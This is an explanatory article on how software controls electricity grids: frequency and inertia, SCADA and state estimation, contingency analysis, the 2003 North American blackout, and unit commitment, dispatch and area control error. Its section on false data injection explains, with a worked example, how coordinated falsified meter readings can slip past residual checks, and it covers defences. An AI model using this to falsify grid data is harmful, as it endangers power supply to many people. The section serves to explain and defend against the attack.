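# Computer control of electricity grids: how it works, how it fails and what AI changes

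## Why a power grid must be controlled every second

An electricity grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity from generators to customers. Computers do most of the work of running the grid. Measurement networks send data on its condition to control rooms, software calculates how much each power station should produce, and automatic devices in the field disconnect equipment or change its output. Some of these devices finish before anyone could read an alarm. This is why a software fault or a cyberattack can do so much harm, and why it matters what AI would change. The grid needs such fast control because of the physics of alternating current.

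Wires store almost no energy, so generators must supply the power customers use, plus the losses in lines and transformers, at the moment it is used. People switch on kettles and clouds pass over solar farms at unscheduled times, so generation and demand constantly drift apart and must be continually rebalanced.

### Frequency and inertia

Alternating current reverses direction many times a second. The number of full cycles per second is the frequency, which engineers hold close to 50 hertz (Hz) in most of the world and 60 Hz in the Americas and parts of Asia. In a conventional power station, the generator's rotation sets the frequency, and all such generators on one grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares them to one large machine. When customers draw more power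 than the turbines deliver, the generators' rotation supplies the difference, and they slow down. When customers draw less, the generators speed up. Frequency is therefore a continuous measure of the balance between generation and demand across the whole grid, and equipment at any generator can measure it.

Inertia, in this field, means the energy stored in the rotating machines. Engineers express it as an inertia constant, H: the number of seconds for which a generator could deliver its full rated power from its rotation alone. Ulbig, Borsche and Andersson (2013), in *Impact of Low Rotational Inertia on Power System Stability and Operation*, put typical values at 2 to 10 seconds. If a large power station fails, its output vanishes at once while demand stays where it was. The remaining generators make up the difference from their stored energy, and the frequency starts to fall at this rate:

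df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency per second, f₀ is the normal frequency, and ΔP is generation minus demand in megawatts (MW), which is negative after a loss of generation. S is the combined rated capacity of the rotating generators still connected, in megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit close to the megawatt for this purpose), and H is their average inertia constant. H × S is their total stored energy. The 2 appears because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy loses about half a percent of its speed.

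A 50 Hz grid that loses 1,000 MW of generation might still have 30,000 MVA of rotating generators connected, with an H of 4 seconds. Those generators would store 120,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and the shortfall would drain 1,000 megawatt-seconds each second. The frequency would start falling at 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would be 1 Hz low after about five seconds.

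Problems start well before that. Ulbig and his co-authors warn that deviations beyond half a hertz may cause many generators to disconnect, which would deepen the shortfall. In the example, the frequency deviates that far in 2.4 seconds. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) worked through a similar American case in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. In most of the United States, automatic devices begin to cut off customers (load shedding) at 59.5 Hz, and their model grid reached that point about two seconds after a 1,000 MW loss. A 2,000 MW loss cut the time to about one second. With a 500 MW loss it took more than six seconds, partly because many motors slow down and draw less power as frequency drops. The formula omits this effect, so it describes the first moments of a disturbance better than the later ones.

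The size of the grid matters as much as the size of the loss. On the continental European grid, which stretches from Portugal to Turkey, 1,000 MW is a small disturbance. When a link exporting that much power to Britain failed, the frequency rose by only 0.043 Hz, at 0.010 to 0.017 Hz per second, according to *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage* by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. The frequency changed at least twelve times more slowly than in the worked example. The frequency at the far ends of such a grid can differ for a second or two, but the disturbance spreads through the whole grid within a few seconds.

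Inertia is also shrinking. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines normally add none, because they connect to the grid through software-controlled electronic devices called inverters. Ulbig and colleagues calculated that Germany's average inertia constant was below 4 seconds for 293 hours of 2012, compared with 6 seconds when only conventional plants are running. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projected that inertia would continue to fall steadily across European grids from 2025 to 2040. If H were 3 seconds instead of 4, the frequency in the worked example would fall by 1 hertz in 3.6 seconds.

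Denholm and colleagues think this is manageable. An inverter can detect a change in frequency and adjust its output many times faster than a steam valve can move, so a grid with enough fast devices needs less inertia. They point to Texas, a fairly small grid that reached a momentary wind share of 58% in 2019 and stayed reliable, helped by customers who let the operator cut their non-critical demand very quickly. The argument is sound as far as frequency goes, but it makes the grid depend on sensors and programs, which a heavy rotor doesn't need to release its energy. NERC notes that such imitations of inertia succeed to varying degrees.

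### Voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Equipment tolerates only a limited range of voltage, and too much or too little can damage machines or cause power cuts. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from one point of the network to the next.

Voltage changes mostly because of reactive power. This is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current system as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse, and it does no useful work for the customer. Voltage rises where equipment generates reactive power and falls where equipment absorbs it, as *Reactive power services* explains. That paper is from National Grid ESO, Britain's system operator before the National Energy System Operator (NESO) took over. A lightly loaded power line generates reactive power and raises the voltage, while a heavily loaded one absorbs it and lowers the voltage.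 Voltage can therefore be as hard to control on a quiet, sunny afternoon, when little power flows on the long lines, as during a winter peak.

Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so low voltage has to be corrected close to where it occurs. A generator in Scotland can help correct a frequency error that began in Cornwall, but it can do almost nothing about low voltage there. In an example from *Electric Grid Control* (Abdallah, 2009), a capacitor, which generates reactive power, was placed beside a customer's equipment and cut the current on the supply line from 564 to 400 amperes without changing the useful power.

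Generators carry automatic regulators that hold the voltage at their own terminals. Control rooms also instruct generators to produce or absorb more reactive power, and switch capacitors and reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) in and out. *Next-Generation Grid Monitoring and Control*, a 2018 brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry research body, notes that switched capacitors and the transformers that adjust voltage in steps usually work with long time delays to limit wear from constant switching. They may therefore lag behind when solar output on local networks swings quickly.

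### The layers of control, by speed

Suppose again that a large power station drops off the grid, this time because of a short circuit. Protection relays, which automatically disconnect equipment when measurements cross a set limit, respond first. At the highest transmission voltages, they detect and clear a short circuit in three to four cycles, or 50 to 80 milliseconds depending on whether the grid runs at 60 or 50 Hz. Inverters can also change their output within milliseconds.

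The next response comes from governors, which control the speed of turbines. When a turbine's shaft slows, its governor opens a valve to admit more steam or water. On a common American setting, a frequency drop of 0.3 Hz calls for extra output equal to a tenth of the generator's capacity, which the generator can supply only if it was running below its maximum. Because the extra output is proportional to the drop, governors stop the fall but leave the frequency somewhat low. In one generator failure on the western North American grid, charted by NERC, the frequency reached its lowest point after about ten seconds.

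Automatic generation control (AGC), software in the control centre, adjusts selected generators every few seconds to return the frequency to normal and correct cross-border flows. Dispatch sets how much each generator should produce over the coming minutes, and software typically recalculates it every 5 to 15 minutes. Control-room staff meanwhile call on reserve (generation or demand reduction held ready), reroute power or, if they must, order cuts in demand. Planners forecast demand hours or days ahead and choose which power stations should be running, since a large thermal plant can take hours to start.

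| Layer | Typical time | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and inverters | Milliseconds | Only beforehand, through settings |
| Generator governors | Seconds | Only beforehand, through settings and spare capacity |
| AGC | Seconds to minutes | Can adjust generators by hand or take over from the software |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Can check and change the computed outputs |
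| Control-room operators | Minutes | Make the decision themselves |
| Planning | Hours to days | Make the decision, with software support |

In Britain, the division between machine and human work is explicit because the system operator buys separate services for each. According to NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026), response services start automatically, while a person in the control room dispatches reserve by hand. The division is much the same in America. Governors and relays act on local measurements without a message from a control centre, while NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) describes the next layer as manual or automated dispatch from a central system.

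Training cannot move that boundary very far. In the worked example, the frequency leaves the safe band in under three seconds, and a control room that receives measurements every few seconds might have only one new reading by then. EPRI adds that even automatic control from the centre may be too slow for some disturbances, because data must travel in, software must detect the threat and a command must travel back out. People control the fast layers in advance, when engineers choose the limit at which a relay trips or how an inverter reacts to low frequency. A bad choice can go unnoticed for years until a disturbance exposes it.

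### Who does what

Until the 1990s, in many countries, a single utility owned and ran both the power stations and the lines. Restructuring then separated these businesses. Generating companies now compete to sell power. Transmission companies maintain the high-voltage network, which forms a mesh, so power can usually reach a town by more than one route. Distribution companies lower the voltage and deliver the power over local lines, many of which branch outwards with no second route.

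The system operator is the organisation that keeps a region's high-voltage grid in balance and within safe limits. In Britain this is NESO, which does not own the pylons. NESO's *What is voltage?* names National Grid Electricity Transmission as the company that maintains the transmission network, with separate distribution operators below it. Generators and suppliers trade among themselves until one hour before delivery. NESO then takes over and pays individual plants to produce more or less than they had planned.

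North America instead divides the work among organisations called balancing authorities, which each match generation to demand in their own area, while reliability coordinators oversee the wider region. The continent has four large grids that are not synchronised with one another. The Texas and Quebec grids each have a single balancing authority, while the eastern and western grids each have many. All the areas within a grid share its frequency, so a shortfall of generation in one area lowers the frequency in all of them.

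An operator like NESO is responsible for balancing a grid whose equipment belongs to others, so it has to work through instructions, contracts and technical rules. The settings that determine what happens in the first second after a fault are in devices that thousands of different owners bought and installed.

### From the telephone to the control-room computer

Early dispatchers worked mainly by telephone. Staff at power stations and substations read out their meters, and the dispatcher told them whether to raise output, lower it or open a switch. Governors already handled second-by-second control, and dispatchers used these calls and a paper diagram to manage most of the slower adjustments.

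*Power System Control Centers* (Wu, Moslehi and Bose, 2005) describes what came next. In the 1950s companies began to use analogue communication links to collect measurements of power station output and of the flows on lines to their neighbours. They used analogue computers to control frequency and cost. Digital computers arrived in the 1960s. Engineers fitted substations with remote terminal units, which gather measurements and pass on commands, and linked them to a central computer. This was the start of SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the network that brings measurements to a control room and carries commands back. Operators could now open a circuit breaker in a distant substation from the control room, without having to phone anyone.

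The 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada sped up this change. The commission that investigated it urged utilities to use digital computers far more widely, including for rapid checks on how close the grid was to its limits. During the 1970s, control centres gained software that cleaned up incoming measurements and then simulated the failure of lines and generators one at a time. This software and the programs for controlling generation together became the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that uses SCADA data to estimate, check and steer the state of the grid.

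SCADA and the EMS are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment, as distinct from the office computers that handle email and billing. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that directly run equipment such as a power station's pumps and valves, are also OT. For decades much of this technology consisted of specialised machines on dedicated lines. Wu and colleagues criticised the old control centres as "too centralized, independent, inflexible, and closed". By the time they wrote, general-purpose computers on local networks had already replaced many of the specialised machines, and the trading side of the control centre communicated over the internet. More open systems made it easier to share data and add new functions, but they also gave outsiders more ways in. By 2018 EPRI was warning that every additional monitoring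 point, control point and communication link increased the grid's exposure to cyberattack.

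## How the control room sees the grid

Control-room operators know the condition of the grid only through measurements. SCADA collects these from substations, and the EMS checks them, tests what a failure would do, and raises alarms. Each stage depends on the one before it, and any of them can stop working while the screens still look normal.

### From the sensor to the screen

Ordinary electronics can't withstand the voltage of a 345-kilovolt (kV) line, so instrument transformers in the substation first scale down the line's current and voltage. One transformer might turn 800 amperes on the line into 4 amperes in a thin wire, while another reduces the voltage. A meter calculates the power from these two signals. The remote terminal unit collects the result and also records whether each circuit breaker (a heavy switch that can disconnect the line) is open or closed.

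A central computer, the master station, collects the latest data from every remote terminal unit over telephone lines, microwave radio or optical fibre. Some systems do this every few seconds and others only every several minutes, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The master station stores the data, and the operator's display refreshes from the stored values. Neighbouring control centres also send each other live data, because a failure in one company's area changes the power flows in the next.

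If the link to one substation fails, operators stop receiving its readings. The last reading may stay on the display, so the software has to mark it as old. Staff can phone the site or drive there. If the master station fails, operators stop receiving readings from every substation and can't switch breakers remotely. AGC also loses the measurements it works from. Power keeps flowing, since governors and relays act on local measurements and the breakers stay where they were, but nobody at the centre can tell how close the grid is to its limits. Companies keep backup control centres in case this happens.

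### State estimation

Raw measurements never quite agree, because every meter has some error and readings arrive at slightly different moments. Some lines also have no meter at all. State estimation turns this imperfect data into one consistent picture of the grid.

A program called the topology processor first maps the network by reading the breaker positions and working out how the lines and generators are connected. The software must then work out the grid's "state", which is the size and angle of the voltage at every junction. The angle is how far the voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere in the alternating cycle. From these values, the software can calculate the flow on every line, including those without meters. On a high-voltage line, the flow is roughly proportional to the difference in angle between the two ends.

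The standard method, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out before showing how to deceive it, starts from a simplified linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x is the unknown state. H is a table of numbers, derived from the network map, that converts any state into the readings the meters should show, and e is the list of meter errors. Weighted least squares chooses the x that minimises

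J(x) = (z − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(z − Hx)

R holds the variance of each meter's error, which is the square of the error's typical size. J is the sum, over all meters, of the squared gap between the actual and expected readings (the residual) divided by that variance. A meter whose typical error is twice another's therefore counts a quarter as much. The state that makes J smallest is x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z.

Suppose that meters A, B and C all measure the same flow, each with a typical error of 2 MW, and read 100, 102 and 140 MW. The only unknown is the flow itself, and because the meters are equally good, the best estimate is their average, 114 MW. The residuals are −14, −12 and +26, so

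J = (14² + 12² + 26²) / 2² = 1,016 / 4 = 254

If the meters had only their usual errors, J would average about 2 (the number of readings minus the number of unknowns) and exceed 6 about one time in twenty. A value of 254 means something is wrong. The software removes the reading with the largest residual, C's, and calculates again. The estimate becomes 101 MW and J falls to 0.5, so the remaining readings pass.

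This only works with enough extra meters. With A and C alone, the estimate would be 120 MW and J would be 200. Operators would know that one meter was wrong but not which. With a single meter, J is always zero, however bad the reading. Real networks rarely have three meters on one flow, but readings can still be checked against one another in other ways. For example, the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so a wrong reading on one line conflicts with the readings on the others.

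The full calculation includes reactive power, and its equations are nonlinear, so the software starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly until the answer settles. Sometimes it never settles, often because the map is wrong. If a line is out of service but the map shows it as connected, no possible state fits the measurements. When the calculation fails, operators still have their raw SCADA readings, but they lose the estimates for unmetered lines, the check on bad meters and the starting point for contingency analysis.

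### False data injection

The residual test is good at catching a broken meter. It can fail completely when someone changes several readings together.

Suppose A, B and C read 100, 102 and 101 MW. The estimate is 101 MW and J is 0.5. An attacker then raises all three readings by 40 MW, to 140, 142 and 141. The estimate rises to 141 MW, which is 40 MW too high, but each reading is as far from the estimate as before, so J stays at 0.5 and the test does not detect the change. Lowering the readings by 40 MW would be more dangerous, since a line carrying 141 MW would appear to carry 101 and operators might miss an overload.

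Liu and his co-authors first presented this idea, false data injection, at a conference in 2009. They showed that a well-informed attacker could evade all the existing detection methods for the linear model, including those designed to catch several related bad readings at once, because these methods relied on bad readings producing large residuals. They tested the attack in simulation on standard model grids. On the largest, with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed to control only 10 to shift one chosen part of the state by a chosen amount. They also found that an attacker can add further error by using the tolerance that the test allows for ordinary meter noise.

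To carry out the attack, an attacker must be able to alter the readings, either at the meters, many of which are inside protected substations, or on their way to the estimator. The attacker must also know the current layout of the network, which changes often as crews take equipment out for maintenance or lines fail. Normally only the control centre has this information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles, and add that their linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids and that experienced operators may notice something odd. But they point to later work by other researchers that used the fuller model and needed less knowledge of the grid.

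One defence is to protect some meters better than others. If the attacker in the example could reach only A and B, the readings would be 140, 142 and 101, and J would jump to about 267, which would expose the problem. But the usual clean-up could then make the estimate worse, because C, the one meter the attacker hadn't altered, would have the largest residual. If the software removed C, the estimate would settle on 141 MW with a J of 0.5. So the EMS also needs to record which meters the operators have most reason to trust.

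Cryptographic authentication helps against someone who alters messages in transit, but not against someone who controls the meter or the computer that stores its readings. Control rooms can also compare the estimate with outside information, such as the demand forecast or a neighbouring company's reading from the far end of the line. Companies can also keep the live network map secret.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of false data injection against a working grid's state estimator. The attackers known to have cut off customers did so by sending commands that opened breakers. This is not very surprising, because an intruder with enough access to falsify many readings consistently may well have easier ways to do damage. For now, false data injection is mainly a reason not to treat a low J as proof that the data have not been falsified.

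### Contingency analysis

A grid can be within all its limits and still be one failure away from exceeding them. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW and are each carrying 300. If one fails, the other must carry all 600 MW. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can lose any single line, transformer or generator without exceeding a limit, a rule known as N−1. In this example, they would have to reduce the combined flow to 500 MW before either line failed.

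Contingency analysis does this check by computer. It takes the network from the state estimator, removes one piece of equipment, recalculates all the flows and voltages, and lists any that would be outside their limits. Then it puts that piece back and removes the next. Control rooms may run the analysis on a schedule (every five minutes, for example), after a major event, or whenever an operator asks. If the analysis stops, operators can still see the current state of the grid, but they no longer know whether the grid would survive the next failure. They may have studies from the day before, but these are of limited use once flows have changed.

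A contingency analysis that gives the wrong answer is worse than one that doesn't run. On 13 November 2025 the utility PacifiCorp planned to briefly take a 500 kV line in Wyoming out of service. Field staff weren't available until noon, four hours later than planned, and by then rising wind generation had pushed more power onto that line and the one beside it. Operators checked the contingency analysis, found no violations, and switched the line off. They didn't know that its alarms had never been turned on, or that wrong parameters kept the analysis from showing the danger, according to *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), an investigation by NERC and WECC, the reliability body for western North America.

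Power shifted onto the neighbouring line, and the voltage there collapsed from about 500 to 138 kV. A relay disconnected that line within 0.4 seconds. Within six seconds, part of the region had separated from the western grid and blacked out. An automatic scheme should have cut wind generation, but operators had raised its threshold to stop it triggering by accident during the switching. The grid lost more than 4,800 MW of generation, and about 250,000 customers in parts of four states lost power for up to nine and a half hours.

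Nobody could have intervened in those six seconds, so the operators' only real chance to act was the check beforehand. WECC and NERC found that problems with the analysis software had persisted for some time and that staff had used workarounds to get studies to run. Operators had come to distrust the software's results for that part of the grid. Some of the companies also relied mainly on one analysis tool and had no way to check its results against another.

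### Alarms

No one can watch thousands of readings at once, so the EMS draws attention to changes with sounds, colours and messages. A status alarm means that a device has changed position, such as a breaker opening. A limit alarm means that a measurement, such as voltage or line flow, has gone outside its permitted range. The EMS also keeps a log, which lets operators reconstruct the order of events. Some newer tools use AI to sort alarms when hundreds arrive together.

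If the alarm system fails and operators know it, they can check the displays one by one, but this is slow, and it's hard to know which of the many screens matters most. If they don't know, they can't tell the failure from a quiet day on the grid. Engineers can guard against this with a separate alarm that sounds when the alarm system stops. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy had no such alarm in August 2003.

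### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Shortly after 4 pm on 14 August 2003, large parts of the north-eastern and midwestern United States and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

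It began in northern Ohio, in FirstEnergy's area. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). Computers at both organisations failed that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

| Time | Control-room computers | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a solution with too much error | |
| 13:31 | | A 597 MW generator near Cleveland disconnects |
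| 14:02 | | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop | |
| 14:41 | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails | |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | | FirstEnergy loses its first 345 kV line |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | | FirstEnergy loses a second 345 kV line |
| 15:41 | MISO's estimator and contingency analysis work again when run by hand | FirstEnergy loses a third 345 kV line |
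| 16:04 | MISO's tools return to automatic operation | |
| 16:06 | | The cascade begins |

MISO's estimator first failed because it treated a 230 kV line as connected when the line was out of service. The estimator had no automatic link to the line's status. An analyst corrected the error and had a good solution by 13:00. To work on the problem, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without turning it back on. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because it had no link to the status of the line that had disconnected at 14:02.

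A MISO engineer suspected that line, but the operator wrongly told him it was in service. He spent another 20 minutes looking for a solution, which was impossible while the model had the line's status wrong. They corrected the model only after a call to the neighbouring coordinator, PJM. Investigators later calculated that the line had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area and mattered only because the error kept the estimator from working. MISO regarded both tools as still under development.

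At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled while it was processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until the server failed. As designed, the system then moved everything to the backup server, including the stalled program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A backup server protects against broken hardware, but this fault was in the software and moved with it.

The rest of the EMS mostly kept collecting accurate data, but with both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. Pens on some paper charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid value, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. AGC also stopped for two short periods, apparently without harm.

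FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures because the system paged them automatically, but they didn't tell the control room. When they restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics looked normal, so they believed they had fixed it and didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. They learned about the alarm failure only at 15:42, when an operator told them. By then the three lines were out of service. The two groups discussed a full restart and decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information while the system restarted.

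All three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44%. Each failure pushed more power onto the lines that remained. The neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) had called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to report that one of the lines had briefly disconnected and reconnected. The operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report. Later calls came from AEP, MISO, PJM, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own staff, but the operators trusted their screens over the callers.

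MISO knew little more. It received the signal that breakers had opened on the first line, but its software didn't associate the breakers with the line, and staff only found out about the loss that evening. Because its estimator wasn't working, MISO also had no warning that losing the next line would cause overloads.

GE Energy, which had supplied FirstEnergy's EMS, took about eight weeks to find the fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), which draws on interviews, reports that engineers searched roughly a million lines of code and reproduced the failure only after slowing the program with deliberate delays. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Two parts of the program could write to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds. When they did, they corrupted the data and sent the alarm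 program into an endless loop. GE sent a fix to more than 100 utilities.

How much blame the software deserves is disputed. GE Energy (2004) objected in a public statement to claims that its product had caused the blackout, and pointed out that operators still had access to accurate information. They did, but they had no reason to look for it. GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the system had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software.

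Both may be right about the code, but the failures around it were more ordinary and easier to prevent. Whatever the bug was, an alarm for the alarm system, or one phone call from the computer staff to the control room, would have alerted operators that their alarms had failed. FirstEnergy also did not routinely run contingency analysis, so its operators had no calculation showing that, after the first line failed at 15:05, the grid could no longer survive the loss of certain others.

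FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled what would have happened if FirstEnergy had deliberately cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. The third line might have failed anyway, because a tree was already touching it. But the cuts would have prevented the loss of a fourth 345 kV line at 16:05:57, which set off the chain of relay operations across the north-east. The task force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented.

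### How often control rooms lose these functions

Partial failures of control-room systems are fairly common. NERC analysed 521 events in which North American organisations lost EMS functions between October 2013 and April 2019, or about eight a month. The organisations reported these events voluntarily, so the real number may be higher. The same reference document also covers the reliability and security risks of such losses and how companies reduce them (NERC, 2021). A newer edition was up for approval in September 2024 (NERC, *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee*, 2024).

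The events vary widely. ERCOT (2026), the system operator for most of Texas, gives its staff these examples: losing the ability to monitor or control equipment remotely, losing contact with remote terminal units, losing data links with other control centres, losing AGC, or getting unacceptable results from the state estimator or contingency analysis. Some of these hide only one substation from an operator, while others affect the whole control room. The length of the loss also matters. MISO's tools were effectively out of use for almost four hours in 2003, and the grid was still recoverable for most of that time.

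None of these losses cuts off customers by itself, because the lines and generators keep working. The danger is that something else goes wrong before the system is back, or that operators act on outdated information. The causes can be mundane. In June 2026 NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two new cases for the industry to study. One was a loss of telecommunications that NERC put down to poor oversight of a contractor. The other involved a SCADA failover, the same kind of switch to backup equipment that failed at FirstEnergy in 2003.

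## How software balances generation and demand

A control room must also decide how much each power station should produce. Software does most of this in four steps: forecasting, unit commitment (deciding which plants to start), dispatch and automatic generation control (AGC). A mistake in an early step limits the later ones. Dispatch can't use a coal plant that nobody started the night before, and AGC can't raise the output of a generator that is already at its maximum.

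### Choosing which plants to start

Operators first forecast demand for each hour of the next day, based mainly on the weather, the calendar and past demand. They also forecast wind and solar output, because other plants must supply the rest of the demand. PJM, the system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, posts its demand forecast and the next day's hourly prices by 13:30 each day under its market rules (PJM, 2023). It also forecasts hourly demand for four days and the daily peaks for the three days after that.

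Unit commitment turns the forecast into a schedule. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the US federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC, explains how. Operators look for the cheapest set of plants for each hour, given each plant's minimum and maximum output, how fast its output can change, and how long it must run once started. They also allow for bad weather, equipment that is out of service and the capacity of the lines. If the cheapest set would be unsafe, they replace some of its plants with more expensive ones.

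The cheapest plant to run may be expensive to start. Suppose a grid needs an extra 200 MW for three hours in the evening. A coal plant that costs $30,000 to start and $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run would cost $42,000 in total, while a gas turbine that costs $2,000 to start and $60 per MWh to run would cost $38,000. If the need lasted ten hours, the coal plant would cost $70,000 and the turbine $122,000. The choice of which plant to start therefore depends on how much power the grid will need in later hours.

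In symbols, a common version of the problem, set out in *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026), is to minimise the sum over all plants and hours of

c × P + n × u + s × v

Here P is a plant's output and c its running cost per MWh. The variable u is 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off, and n is the hourly cost of keeping it on at all. The variable v is 1 only in the hour when the plant starts, and s is the cost of starting. Each plant must also satisfy

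Pmin × u ≤ P ≤ Pmax × u

When u is 0, both limits are zero, so the plant produces nothing. Other constraints limit how fast plants can change output, set how long they must stay on or off, require generation to match demand, and keep power flows within the limits of the lines.

### Why nobody can do this by hand

The on/off choices make the problem hard. ERCOT has more than 1,460 generating units. If each could simply be on or off, the number of combinations for a single hour would have 440 digits. An experienced planner could rule out most of them at a glance, but could never show that the chosen plan was the cheapest safe one. Even with computers, no known method can guarantee a quick exact answer as the grid grows, because unit commitment is NP-hard, as *Solving Sparse Mixed-Integer Quadratic Problems* (2025) notes. In the worst case, the solving time of standard commercial programs rises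 exponentially with the number of generators, according to *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Economic Horizons* (2026).

Time is also short. *Optimization models and algorithms for the Unit Commitment problem* (2026) puts the day-ahead window at about three hours, most of which is spent checking data and analysing the network. That leaves 10 to 15 minutes for the solver.

A solver first lets u take any value between 0 and 1, as if a plant could be 30% on. This version of the problem is much easier to solve, and no real schedule can cost less than its solution. The solver then fixes some plants as on or off, one branch of possibilities at a time, and avoids examining every combination by dropping any branch that can't beat the best schedule found so far. It stops once that schedule's cost is close enough to the theoretical minimum. The usual linear models leave out voltage limits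 and reactive power, so even an optimal schedule needs a separate check that voltages will stay within their limits.

People could run a large grid without the software by using a rougher plan with wider safety margins, but it would cost more.

### Dispatch

Operators usually fix the on/off choices before they calculate dispatch and prices, as *PowerMarketJax* (2026) notes. This makes dispatch a much easier problem. It is to choose the output Pᵢ of each running plant i so as to

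minimise Σ cᵢPᵢ

subject to

Σ Pᵢ = D (total output equals demand plus losses)

−Lₖ ≤ Fₖ ≤ Lₖ (the flow F on each line k stays within its limit L, in either direction)

Pᵢ,min ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ,max (each plant stays within its own limits)

Suppose a city needs 300 MW. A distant plant can generate all of it at $20 per MWh, but the line to the city can carry only 200 MW. A plant in the city charges $50 per MWh. If the line had no limit, the distant plant would supply all 300 MW for $6,000 an hour. Because of the limit, it supplies 200 MW and the city plant supplies 100 MW, for a total of $9,000 an hour. One more megawatt-hour would cost $50 in the city and $20 at the other end of the line. This is why many American markets set different prices at different locations.

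Dispatch is recalculated throughout the day because demand changes and plants fail. In *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing*, Baizman (2019) described PJM's sequence of calculations, which looked about eight hours ahead, then two hours, one hour and ten minutes. The ten-minute calculation ran automatically every three minutes. According to tariff text from PJM (2022), the program calculates a dispatch for each five-minute target, starting from the state estimator's estimates of generation, demand, losses and line flows.

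### Holding reserve

Operators hold reserve because a schedule that exactly matched the forecast would fail as soon as a plant broke down. In conventional operation, they start from the largest sudden loss the grid must survive. For Texas, NERC's standards require at least 1,430 MW, enough to cover the worst single failure. ERCOT holds more because its grid is small and has little outside help. In 1988 it set a minimum of 2,300 MW, which covers the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit. Customers who have agreed to disconnect automatically at 59.7 Hz can provide up to 60% of this. Operators hold further reserve for forecast errors, and usually size it according to how wrong past forecasts have been.

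Reserve also has to be in the right place. In the city example, the distant plant's spare capacity can't reach the city because the line is already full. If the city needs 100 MW of reserve and its $50 plant has a capacity of 180 MW, that plant can generate only 80 MW. A third plant, which charges $70 and is too slow to count as reserve, must supply the other 20 MW, and the total cost rises from $9,000 to $9,400 an hour.

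Until recently, ERCOT mostly settled such trade-offs a day ahead and then left the reserves fixed while it dispatched energy. Since 5 December 2025, its software has calculated energy and reserves together every five minutes (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). The real-time calculation often moved reserves to different plants from those chosen the day before. After launch, ERCOT had to correct parts of the new system by changing the solver model and tightening the tolerance that determines when an answer is good enough.

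### Automatic generation control

Demand never follows the dispatch plan exactly. AGC corrects the difference, and it has to do so without every area reacting to every other area's problems. Each balancing authority therefore calculates its own area control error (ACE), the number of megawatts by which it is out of balance:

ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

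Interchange is the area's net export to its neighbours, so imports count as negative. B is the frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that represents how much the area's generators and customers respond by themselves when frequency changes. The 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. This version leaves out a correction for known meter errors, which is normally zero. NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015) gives the full formula.

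Suppose an area on a 60 Hz grid has agreed to export 1,000 MW but is exporting 1,020. Its B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz:

ACE = (1,020 − 1,000) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60) = 20 − 10 = +10 MW

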